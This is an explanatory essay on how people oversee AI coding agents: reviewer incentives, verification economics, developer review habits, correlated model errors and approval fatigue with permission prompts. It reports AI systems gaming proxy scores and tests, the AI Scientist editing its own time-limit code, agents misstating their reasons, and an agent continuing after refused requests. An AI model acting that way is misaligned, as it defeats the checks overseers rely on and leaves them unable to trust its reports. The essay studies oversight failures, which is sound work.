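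Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of the items and paying the reviewer a bonus for each planted error she corrects. If the firm planted errors in 5% of items, a bonus of $400 per catch would make the 2.9-minute check worthwhile for her and cost the firm about $5 an item, however rare the AI's own errors became. This works only if she can't tell the planted errors from real ones, and someone has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer. That seems manageable for image labelling but would take more care with code that a team is about to release.

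### When every firm chooses for itself

A firm that has solved its incentive problem may still choose an amount of checking that is wrong for everyone else. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, studies this in a model of a whole economy. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and each agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns a "proxy score". For example, an agent might use capacity to pass a performance test without delivering the software the firm wanted. The agent values both the score and the firm's profit. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes the score less attractive to the agent. Each additional unit of verification costs more than the last.

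Pinter finds that owners can buy too much verification. Each owner treats wages as fixed, but when all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms want more workers, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, so the agents shift some effort back to raising the score, and verification achieves less than each owner expected. With nothing else at stake, people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less.

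The model also contains a common loss, an event that destroys part of everyone's income and becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity. No single owner can noticeably change that probability, so owners ignore it, which pushes them toward verifying too little. Pinter leaves open which effect is larger. The result is clearer for a small, coordinated shift in firms' spending from AI capacity to verification, which raises welfare. Better control makes up for the lost capacity, so useful output stays about the same, while both diversion and the risk of a common loss fall.

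These are theoretical results about small changes from what firms would choose anyway, and the wage effect appears only if firms across the economy act together. Verification in the model also changes what agents do, whereas a reviewer mostly catches mistakes they have already made. Still, many firms are now adding agents faster than review, and Pinter's last result gives a reason to doubt that this mix is right, even if each firm has correctly weighed its own costs and benefits.

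### Where the arithmetic fails

A reviewer can't know p for the next pull request. She can estimate it from the errors she has found, but how many she finds depends on how carefully she checks. Suppose she believes p is 1% and spends 2.9 minutes on each item, but p is actually 5%. She catches a quarter of the errors, or about one in every 80 items, which looks like good evidence for 1% unless she accounts for the errors she misses. Her underestimate costs about $36 an item. Believing p is 5% when it is actually 1% costs about $12 an item, so with these numbers it is safer to overestimate the risk.

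People may also check the wrong parts of an AI system's work. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) studies the hypothesis that people judge AI systems too much by what humans find hard. A system that handles difficult tasks may still miscount the letters in a word. A reviewer who expects AI to struggle where humans do would read the complicated parts of a change closely and skip the simple part that contains the error.

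L is no easier to estimate, because a few very large losses can make up most of the average. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 escaped errors cost $200 each and the other costs $180,200. The average is $2,000, as in the example. But a reviewer who has seen 50 escaped errors has a 60% chance of never having seen an expensive one. If she estimates L at $200, she will conclude that no check is worth the time, even at p = 5%.

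The formula also treats each item separately, although an agent that misunderstands how a shop stores dates may repeat the error everywhere. A 1% chance that all of 1,000 items are wrong has the same expected loss as a separate 1% chance for each. But in the first case, a single 19-minute check of one item has an 85% chance of exposing the problem if it exists, and skipping the check risks losing $2 million at once. Different checks can also miss the same errors. Two checks that each catch 75% of errors would together catch 94% if their misses were independent, but only 75% if their misses were identical. Similarly, the agent's tests missed the error in its discount code because both the tests and the code assumed London time.

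Minimising an average cost makes sense only for a firm that can survive a bad run. When the expected escaped loss is $15 an item, 0.75% of items carry an escaped error, so at least one error is almost certain to escape among 1,000 items. An online shop can live with that if it can find the wrong refunds and correct them. If a single escape could destroy the only copy of its customer records, the shop needs a backup, or a block on deleting them, more than a few extra minutes of reading. If being able to undo mistakes also reduces L from $2,000 to $200, no check saves more than it costs at p = 5%, and a quick approval is reasonable.

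Some losses fall on people who have no say in the check. Pinter mentions the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case in which one firm's agents caused losses for another. At the shop, suppose a refund error costs the business $2,000 and its customers another $8,000. At p = 5%, the shop would choose the 19-minute check if it counted only its own loss, but a 35-minute check is best when the customers' losses are included. If the shop had to compensate its customers, their $8,000 would become part of its own costs, and it would have a reason to choose the 35-minute check.

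## The shortcuts developers use and whether they catch errors

The cost calculations assumed a curve that gives the share of errors a reviewer catches for each minute she spends. Real developers have no such curve and rely on habits, such as reading the agent's plan or looking at the test results. However long a developer spends on a habit, she can catch only the errors it reveals. Dhanorkar and colleagues described these habits from their interviews, and several other studies provide some evidence of how reliable the habits are.

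### What 17 developers did

The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted people who knew agents well. Of the 17 participants, 12 used agents daily for work and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The sample leaned towards Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because developers elsewhere had signed confidentiality agreements and hesitated to talk. Most participants worked at well-funded firms that gave them early access to new features, and the cost of running agents hardly affected how they supervised them.

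Before a task, all the developers saw a need to constrain the agent, but some put much more work into it than others. One constantly improved a file of standing instructions and called it "the most important asset". Another used the agent's default mode and had barely looked at the settings. A third had no say because another team had set the agent up. Most relied on the prompt for each task and felt they had little control over what happened next.

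Planning took more effort. The developers drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices, and cut large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. When the agent kept misunderstanding, one of them would write the crucial lines himself and give them to it. It was hard to know how much to spell out. One developer gave the example of asking for a program that travels from X to Y and stops at T for a break. He said an agent will build in the stop at T, whereas a good programmer would also make its length adjustable.

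Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, describe a similar problem in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory was testing how well agents do its ordinary work, and its scientists argued over how much of the method to put in the prompt. A detailed prompt could hand the agent the solution. In one small experiment it also cost more to run, but the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt. (Passi is also an author of the interview study, so the two are not fully independent.)

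Once an agent was running, the developers rarely watched it. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and the few who opened the log only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Intervening didn't help much. One developer found that an agent would not get back on track after a correction, so she had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could do without watching because they assigned small tasks, which agents finished quickly. If so, not watching may not be safe for someone who leaves an agent alone for an afternoon.

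Huang and colleagues, who observed developers at work and surveyed others, seem to have found the opposite. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced developers in that study kept control through detailed prompts, staged plans and continuous supervision. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the study as evidence that developers repeatedly steer and edit an agent's output because they don't trust a first attempt. The two accounts may be compatible, since a developer who assigns one small step at a time and checks each result is supervising more or less continuously, even if she never looks at the screen while the agent works.

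How much developers checked the code after the run depended on what it was for. A developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how it worked. Another, who built demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "just run wild". Developers found reviewing harder than they were used to, since they hadn't written the code. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Whenever they asked the agent to fix a problem, they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

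Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four heuristics, or rules of thumb, that developers used in this final review. At first, one researcher saw them as risky shortcuts and another saw them as coping mechanisms. They went back to the transcripts to look at why the developers used the heuristics, and agreed to call them imperfect but necessary shortcuts to a good-enough review, a case of satisficing.

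This explains why developers take the shortcuts, but not whether the shortcuts are risky. A developer who skims because he has far too much to read may still miss half the errors. We can't tell from the interviews how often developers miss errors, and newer agents have since replaced the ones they described.

### Judging the work by its plan

Five of the developers judged an agent's work largely by its plan. "I just look at the plan", one said, adding that he didn't care what the agent did in between. Another found criticising every step too slow, so he first worked on the requirements, technical design and task list until the agent could "blindly follow" them.

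Developers who use this shortcut check the agent's plan instead of its code. This works only if the plan is correct and includes the decisions that matter, and the agent follows it. The agent at the online shop followed its plan, but the plan left out whose date to use.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely agents stick to a plan. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a code repository, with four different models. The tasks were real bug reports. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and validate the fix with tests. Each run received a score:

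compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned steps that the agent took, and order is the share that it took in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent added other kinds of steps. An agent that goes straight from finding the code to changing it takes two of the four planned steps, in the right order, and adds nothing, so its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

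Compliance with the plan varied a lot between models. Devstral-small, a small coding model, took the planned steps in order but added others. The other three often skipped reproducing the bug, and GPT-5 mini did so mainly when the bug was easy. On a harder set of problems, compliance was 13% lower on average. Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps helped them fix more bugs. Liu and colleagues think that a plan has less influence as more file contents and error messages follow it.

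How much a reviewer can infer about the result from an agent's compliance with the plan depends on the model. For two of the four models, successful runs were significantly more compliant than failed ones. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs were if anything more compliant, because the model kept to the plan when a bug was hard. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, but each also fixed some that it had failed to fix with the plan. Chance explains many of these cases. In others, the agent with the plan had written a test to reproduce the bug, as the plan required, but got the test wrong and kept changing the code to try to pass it.

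So a plan makes a good result more likely, but seeing that an agent followed it is weak evidence that the result is right. The study doesn't show exactly how weak this evidence is for the developers in the interviews, because Liu and colleagues gave the agents the same four-step plan for every bug, whereas the developers worked out plans for particular tasks, down to the classes and data flow. Also, none of the four models was among the strongest when the paper appeared.

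Standing instructions are closer to everyday practice. Voria and colleagues studied 621 versions of the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session, and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made under them. They used a language model to extract the instructions and write scripts that check whether a commit obeys them. They could test 2,053 instructions on at least one relevant commit. On average, agents obeyed an instruction 59.8% of the time, but the median was 100%. This means they always followed at least half of the instructions and almost never followed some others. So a developer who sees an agent obey some of her instructions can't safely assume that it obeys the rest.

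Voria and colleagues checked 94 of the scripts by hand and found that 67 tested the instruction correctly. Some of the rest were too strict, such as those that required a file name the instruction gave only as an example. Others counted a commit as following the instruction when the instruction didn't apply to it. Many instructions also leave no trace in the code. If a developer tells the agent to run a linter, a program that flags questionable code, the finished files don't show whether it did. Security instructions, whose violation could do the most harm, were especially hard to test. The language model had judged 99 of them checkable, but only 18 made it into the results.

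Some developers also looked at the reasons an agent gave for its actions. One estimated that 10% of the time his agent was wrong about why it had done something, but still sounded very confident. Passi and Singh conclude from other research that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They also cite the AI Scientist, a research system Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The developers who confined their agents to a sandbox had protection that didn't depend on the agents' cooperation, as long as the agents couldn't change the sandbox.

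### Treating passed tests as proof

The developers relied on tests even more directly. One asked the agent to run them and show him the results, which were easier to review than the code. Another reasoned that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured exactly what the product manager or designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code.

That is true, but the condition is very hard to meet. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two ways tests fall short. With a coverage gap, no test runs the changed code. With a semantic blind spot, a test runs the changed code but accepts behaviour that only looks correct. The online shop's tests for discount codes had a semantic blind spot.

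*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two studies that measured how often this happens by examining code that had already passed. Both used SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports on which an agent succeeds if its fix passes tests written by the project's developers. Aleithan and colleagues reviewed 251 fixes by SWE-agent with GPT-4, now an old model, and found that 12.75% had passed despite being incorrect. The other study looked at three later systems on a part of the benchmark that people had checked for quality, and found that an average of 7.8% of the passing fixes were wrong.

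With the costs from the previous section, an error probability of 7.8% would justify a check of about 23 minutes after the tests have passed. This assumes that a reader finds these errors as easily as any others, which may be too optimistic because the tests have already missed them.

The 7.8% is the share of passing fixes that are wrong, not the share of errors that the tests missed. Suppose an agent submits 100 fixes and 40 fail the tests, all of them wrong. If 7.8% of the 60 that pass are also wrong, that adds about five errors, so the tests have caught 40 of 45, or 89%. Now suppose a better agent submits 100 fixes and only ten fail, all of them wrong. If 7.8% of the 90 that pass are also wrong, the tests have caught ten of about 17 errors, or 59%. A developer using the better agent would see fewer failures and get better code, but her tests would catch a smaller share of the errors.

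People wrote the tests in SWE-bench, but developers often have an agent write them, and then a failure may come from an error in the test. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) used machine-written tests to filter out bad fixes from several leading agents. A larger share of the remaining fixes was correct, but only 47.9% to 72.8% of the correct fixes survived. An earlier method kept 30% to 41% of them. A developer who trusts such tests completely will spend time repairing code that was already right.

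A change can also pass its tests and still be unfit to merge. According to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), many fixes that pass the tests for individual parts of a program fail the project's broader automated checks because they violate its style rules or break something elsewhere. The paper doesn't say how often this happens.

Bad code can produce a correct result, as happened in the biology laboratory. The scientists had filmed fruit flies while a light went on and off, and asked an agent to compare the flies' speed in each condition. The proper method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead duplicated one fly's data to stand in for the whole group. This fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the team's tolerance and the agent passed. The team noticed the error only when they reviewed how the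 agent had arrived at the numbers.

The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On a different set of flies, the same code could easily have given a wrong answer. We can't tell from a single case how common this is, particularly when the laboratory was looking for such failures. But the case does show that any test that compares only the final output with an expected value can pass an agent that was right by luck.

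### Skimming for signs of trouble

Before submitting code, one developer looked over the names and inputs of all the functions and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another spot-checked whether the agent had overlooked important files. For large changes, he had it draw a diagram of how data moved through the code and checked that the main parts were connected correctly.

Developers skim instead of reading everything, which can be a lot even for a trivial task. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Skimming catches an error if it is visible in the parts a person looks at.

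*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in an agent's work. Its three studies each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows the user its plan, a log of its actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could correct the agent at any time, but the final result was still wrong in one of nine completed pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts, and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate,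 but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The second study involved no multitasking. Participants saw a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was correct, with one of three summaries to help them. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for the answer, whether it met them, and what the agent had assumed. The researchers made these summaries by hand.

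| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' reasons are perhaps more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. They were judging the answer by the process, much as developers might judge code by its plan, and the flowchart made that process easy to see but left out the details where the agent had gone wrong.

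For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification and linked each item to the evidence in the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with it and four with the original display, with about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original display and 37 of 48 with the new one. Based on the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The small improvement came entirely from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the original display and none with the new one.

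The new interface did seem to save time. Participants who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with it, compared with 271 without it. But when participants missed an error, those using the new interface were more confident that the answer was right, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this may be because the interface put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even where the claim was false.

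These results are uncertain because the study had only twelve participants. The paper expresses each effect in standard deviations so that different measures can be compared. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The reduction in time was 0.65, but its interval just includes zero. The rise in misplaced confidence was 0.85, and its interval starts at 0.01. So the evidence that the interface misled people is slightly stronger than the evidence that it made them faster.

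These were web searches, and errors in code may be easier or harder to spot. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task again themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. People who skim at work may well catch fewer than 54% of errors.

Skimming can work better when a person knows exactly what a correct result looks like. In the biology laboratory, one task was to work out from video when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher would look at a plot of the left and right front legs. The two legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, he can see within seconds that something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

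He also described an error that the same plot can't reveal. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without allowing for this may shift every label by one frame of video. The code still runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. Similarly, a developer who looks over the names of functions may notice one that shouldn't be there, but he won't see a wrong date inside another function.

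### Trusting agents in unfamiliar territory

The developers trusted the model most when they knew least about the code it was writing. One said he usually had to trust the model when it used a library (a package of ready-made code) he had never worked with. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", though he admitted he wasn't qualified to judge Go.

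In these cases the developer relies on the agent's apparent competence instead of his own knowledge. That works only if the agent is reliable on the tasks where he can't judge its reliability. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it, but also signs that developers trust the agent because they have to.

The Go developer read everything, so he saved no time, but he lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. More reading would have caught hardly any more errors. By the cost calculation, it would then be rational for him to read less, but the expected loss would stay the same. Twenty minutes from a colleague who knows Go might help more than his whole afternoon of reading.

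One developer got a second opinion without a colleague by giving the same prompt to two different agents. If their reports were similar, he had more confidence in both. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the reports are correct if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time and, for simplicity, that two wrong agents always give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1.2%. But if one agent is wrong half the time when the other is wrong, both are right 85% of the time and both are wrong 5% of the time, so the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is 5.6%. Agreement then cuts the risk of error by a little less than half, though the developer may have expected the risk to nearly disappear.

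Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies with no publicly known connection did so on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

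*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Asking all three models was therefore only slightly more informative than asking one.

Adding many more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

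Some of this agreement occurs because one wrong option is especially tempting, and two models may choose it even if they have little else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often two models agree on a wrong answer with how strongly the question draws other models to the same one. The distinction matters when choosing two models that are as different as possible, but a developer looking at two matching wrong reports is misled whatever the cause.

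All of these results come from questions answered with a number or a choice from fixed options. Code can go wrong in many more ways, so two agents may be less likely to make the same mistake. Comparing their code is still useful, mainly when they disagree, because then at least one of them is wrong or the request was ambiguous, and the developer knows where to look. Their agreement is least informative about anything missing from the prompt, since both agents received the same one. If the prompt asks for discount codes to expire at the end of their last day without specifying a time zone, both agents may well choose London time.

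## Approving an agent's actions one by one and why attention falls

A developer who reads an agent's plan or test results learns something about the code, but little about what the agent did to her computer while writing it. A command can delete files or send data somewhere without leaving a trace in the finished code. Permission prompts let her stop such a command before it runs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

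### What a permission prompt asks of the user

The program that runs an agent checks each of the agent's commands against a list of rules. Reading a file, for example, usually needs no permission. If the rules don't determine whether to allow a command, the program pauses the agent and shows the command to the user, who can approve it once, approve all commands of that kind from then on, or refuse it.

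A refusal doesn't end the task, because the agent usually looks for another way to do it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner described refusing several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits those refusals should have set.

To answer a prompt well, the user has to work out what the command will do, whether it belongs to the task, and whether she could undo it. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Prompts for file edits are more informative because they show the old and new text side by side.

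*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper also examined 290 incident reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect on the files clear. At the online shop, the agent might ask to run a script that clears test data. If the shop's settings point to the live database, the script will delete real discount codes, and the developer couldn't discover this even by reading the prompt carefully.

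Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey of 107 practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Some 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But the number of requests wears people down. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

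### What a 97% approval rate proves

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post from August, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether.

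Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but the rate alone is weak evidence for this. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, almost the same as a person who reads nothing and approves them all. Real users refuse more often than either, presumably because they also turn down harmless commands they don't want. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. The rise since then could mean that people have become less careful or that newer models propose fewer bad commands.

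Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to say no. Anthropic sees this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more than individual commands. They may well do so, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer can reject a safe plan because she would prefer a different design. Once she has accepted a plan, most of the commands that carry it out involve no new design choices. The rejection rates for plans and commands would probably differ even if users read both with equal care.

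The sessions in which users chose to bypass approval prompts are better evidence of how people feel about the prompts. They don't prove that these users were careless, because someone working in a sandbox may have little to lose. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, researchers have to know which commands are dangerous.

### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

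Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which another AI model checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well however long the session had lasted.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode let through. It follows that both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

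Anthropic designed this study and used it to justify a decision about its own product. The result may still be right, but Anthropic left out some details that would help readers judge it. It doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous they looked or how closely they resembled the ones auto mode was built to catch. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

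The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and could reasonably assume that nothing there was worth protecting. Developers at work may be more careful because they have their own files and customers to worry about, or less careful because they have deadlines and nobody is evaluating their clicks. With 1,053 testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, but the difference between this setting and a real workplace could be far larger.

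Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. If the vendor chose at random when to show each tester the command, longer sessions probably did make people less careful. But if the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, they would be overrepresented among those who had seen 50, and part of the fall would come from differences between the testers. The post doesn't describe how the vendor chose when to show the command.

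Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them for harm, and 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work in which serious harm is possible.

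The experiment is good evidence that people who click through prompts miss most dangerous commands, even obvious ones, but much weaker evidence about people who read each command. In an earlier post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

### Why people miss dangerous requests

Psychologists studied this kind of failure long before AI agents existed. During the Second World War, radar operators tended to miss signals after watching for a while, and Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in laboratory experiments published in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 15% of these longer jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

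A permission prompt is harder to overlook than a jump of the pointer because work stops until the user answers, but she can still stop reading what it says. People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In a 2015 study, Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings, and activity in the visual areas fell sharply the second time the same warning appeared. Permission prompts also look much alike. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees worried about them at first, but after many similar requests "I stopped caring". In the survey, 34% said they had become less careful over time.

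When this happens with an agent's requests, people call it approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, named it as a core weakness of human approval. Anthropic's experiment can't separate habituation from the vigilance decrement, because a tester who has seen more prompts has usually also been working longer.

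Fatigue of either kind explains only a small part of the testers' misses. Even early in a session, about 83% of them approved the dangerous command. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that asks about every action can be less safe than one that asks rarely, because people answer a few questions more carefully than hundreds. That is plausible, but if these testers are typical, asking less often would prevent only a small share of misses.

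The rarity of bad actions may explain more of what reviewers miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people often miss things they seldom find. Their participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

In a newer experiment (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of these, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The comparison is rough because unwanted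 requests were much more common here, the prompts described each action in plain language, and the sessions took only about 11 minutes. Any of these differences could have helped participants block more.

Other results from the same study suggest that the rarity of unwanted actions is not the whole explanation. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically, so seven of the remaining ten requests were for unwanted actions. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the first group. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions, although it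 saw fewer prompts than the first group.

Inattention may not explain some of those approvals. In the first group, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. They may have read about the call and found it helpful. Yan counted it as unwanted because nobody had asked for it.

Automation bias is another reason people approve too much. By the time a person reviews a command, the agent has already chosen it, and the agent is usually right. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer that warned of problems. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the problems it failed to warn about, while students without it noticed 97% of those problems.

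In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a coding agent. Their 36 participants received code that was correct, code with a defect that made a test fail, or code with a defect that passed all the tests available to them. Participants readily noticed the defects that caused a failure, but they often missed those that passed the tests and were still highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. The study concerned finished code, so it doesn't measure how people answer permission prompts. But people answering a prompt also have no failure to alert them, because the command hasn't run yet.

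### Checking less on purpose and checking less without noticing

Approving quickly can be reasonable. By the earlier calculation, a request that can do very little harm isn't worth the time it takes to read. Several people Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention when the agent was running in a sandbox, which is sensible if the sandbox works.

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI systems and heard that people checked less both deliberately and without noticing. One participant said, "I know I am doing it", and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said they might not notice when they were really busy. A third realised they had been checking less only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

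Deliberately checking less and losing attention can look identical in a log of approvals, but they should affect different requests. Someone who cuts back on purpose has some idea of which requests matter and still reads those, while someone whose attention has lapsed will approve a dangerous command as readily as a harmless one. The practitioners who said they look harder at deletions were describing a deliberate cut. The testers who approved a clearly dangerous command had either decided that nothing in the test environment mattered or stopped reading, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

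Even the decline in attention within a session could be partly rational, because fifty harmless requests in a row are some evidence that the next one will be harmless too. But a person who hasn't read those requests knows only that nothing has visibly gone wrong, which is about as much as Hollnagel's saw operator knew before his accident. An obviously dangerous command also takes only a moment to recognise, so not looking saves little time.

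An unnoticed lapse is harder to correct. A manager can persuade a developer to change a deliberate habit, but a developer who thinks she is already paying attention will assume that the advice is for someone else. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough either. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. (Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.)

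Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does reliably, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails, which is when she is needed most. The damage they describe includes gradual loss of skill, fatigue and automation bias.

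Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened. Companies often train models on people's reactions. If a tired user approves whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, and a company counts her approval as success, its next model may learn to produce more such summaries, and she will check even less. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn about tools that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, since a hundred quick clicks may reflect only that she was in a hurry.

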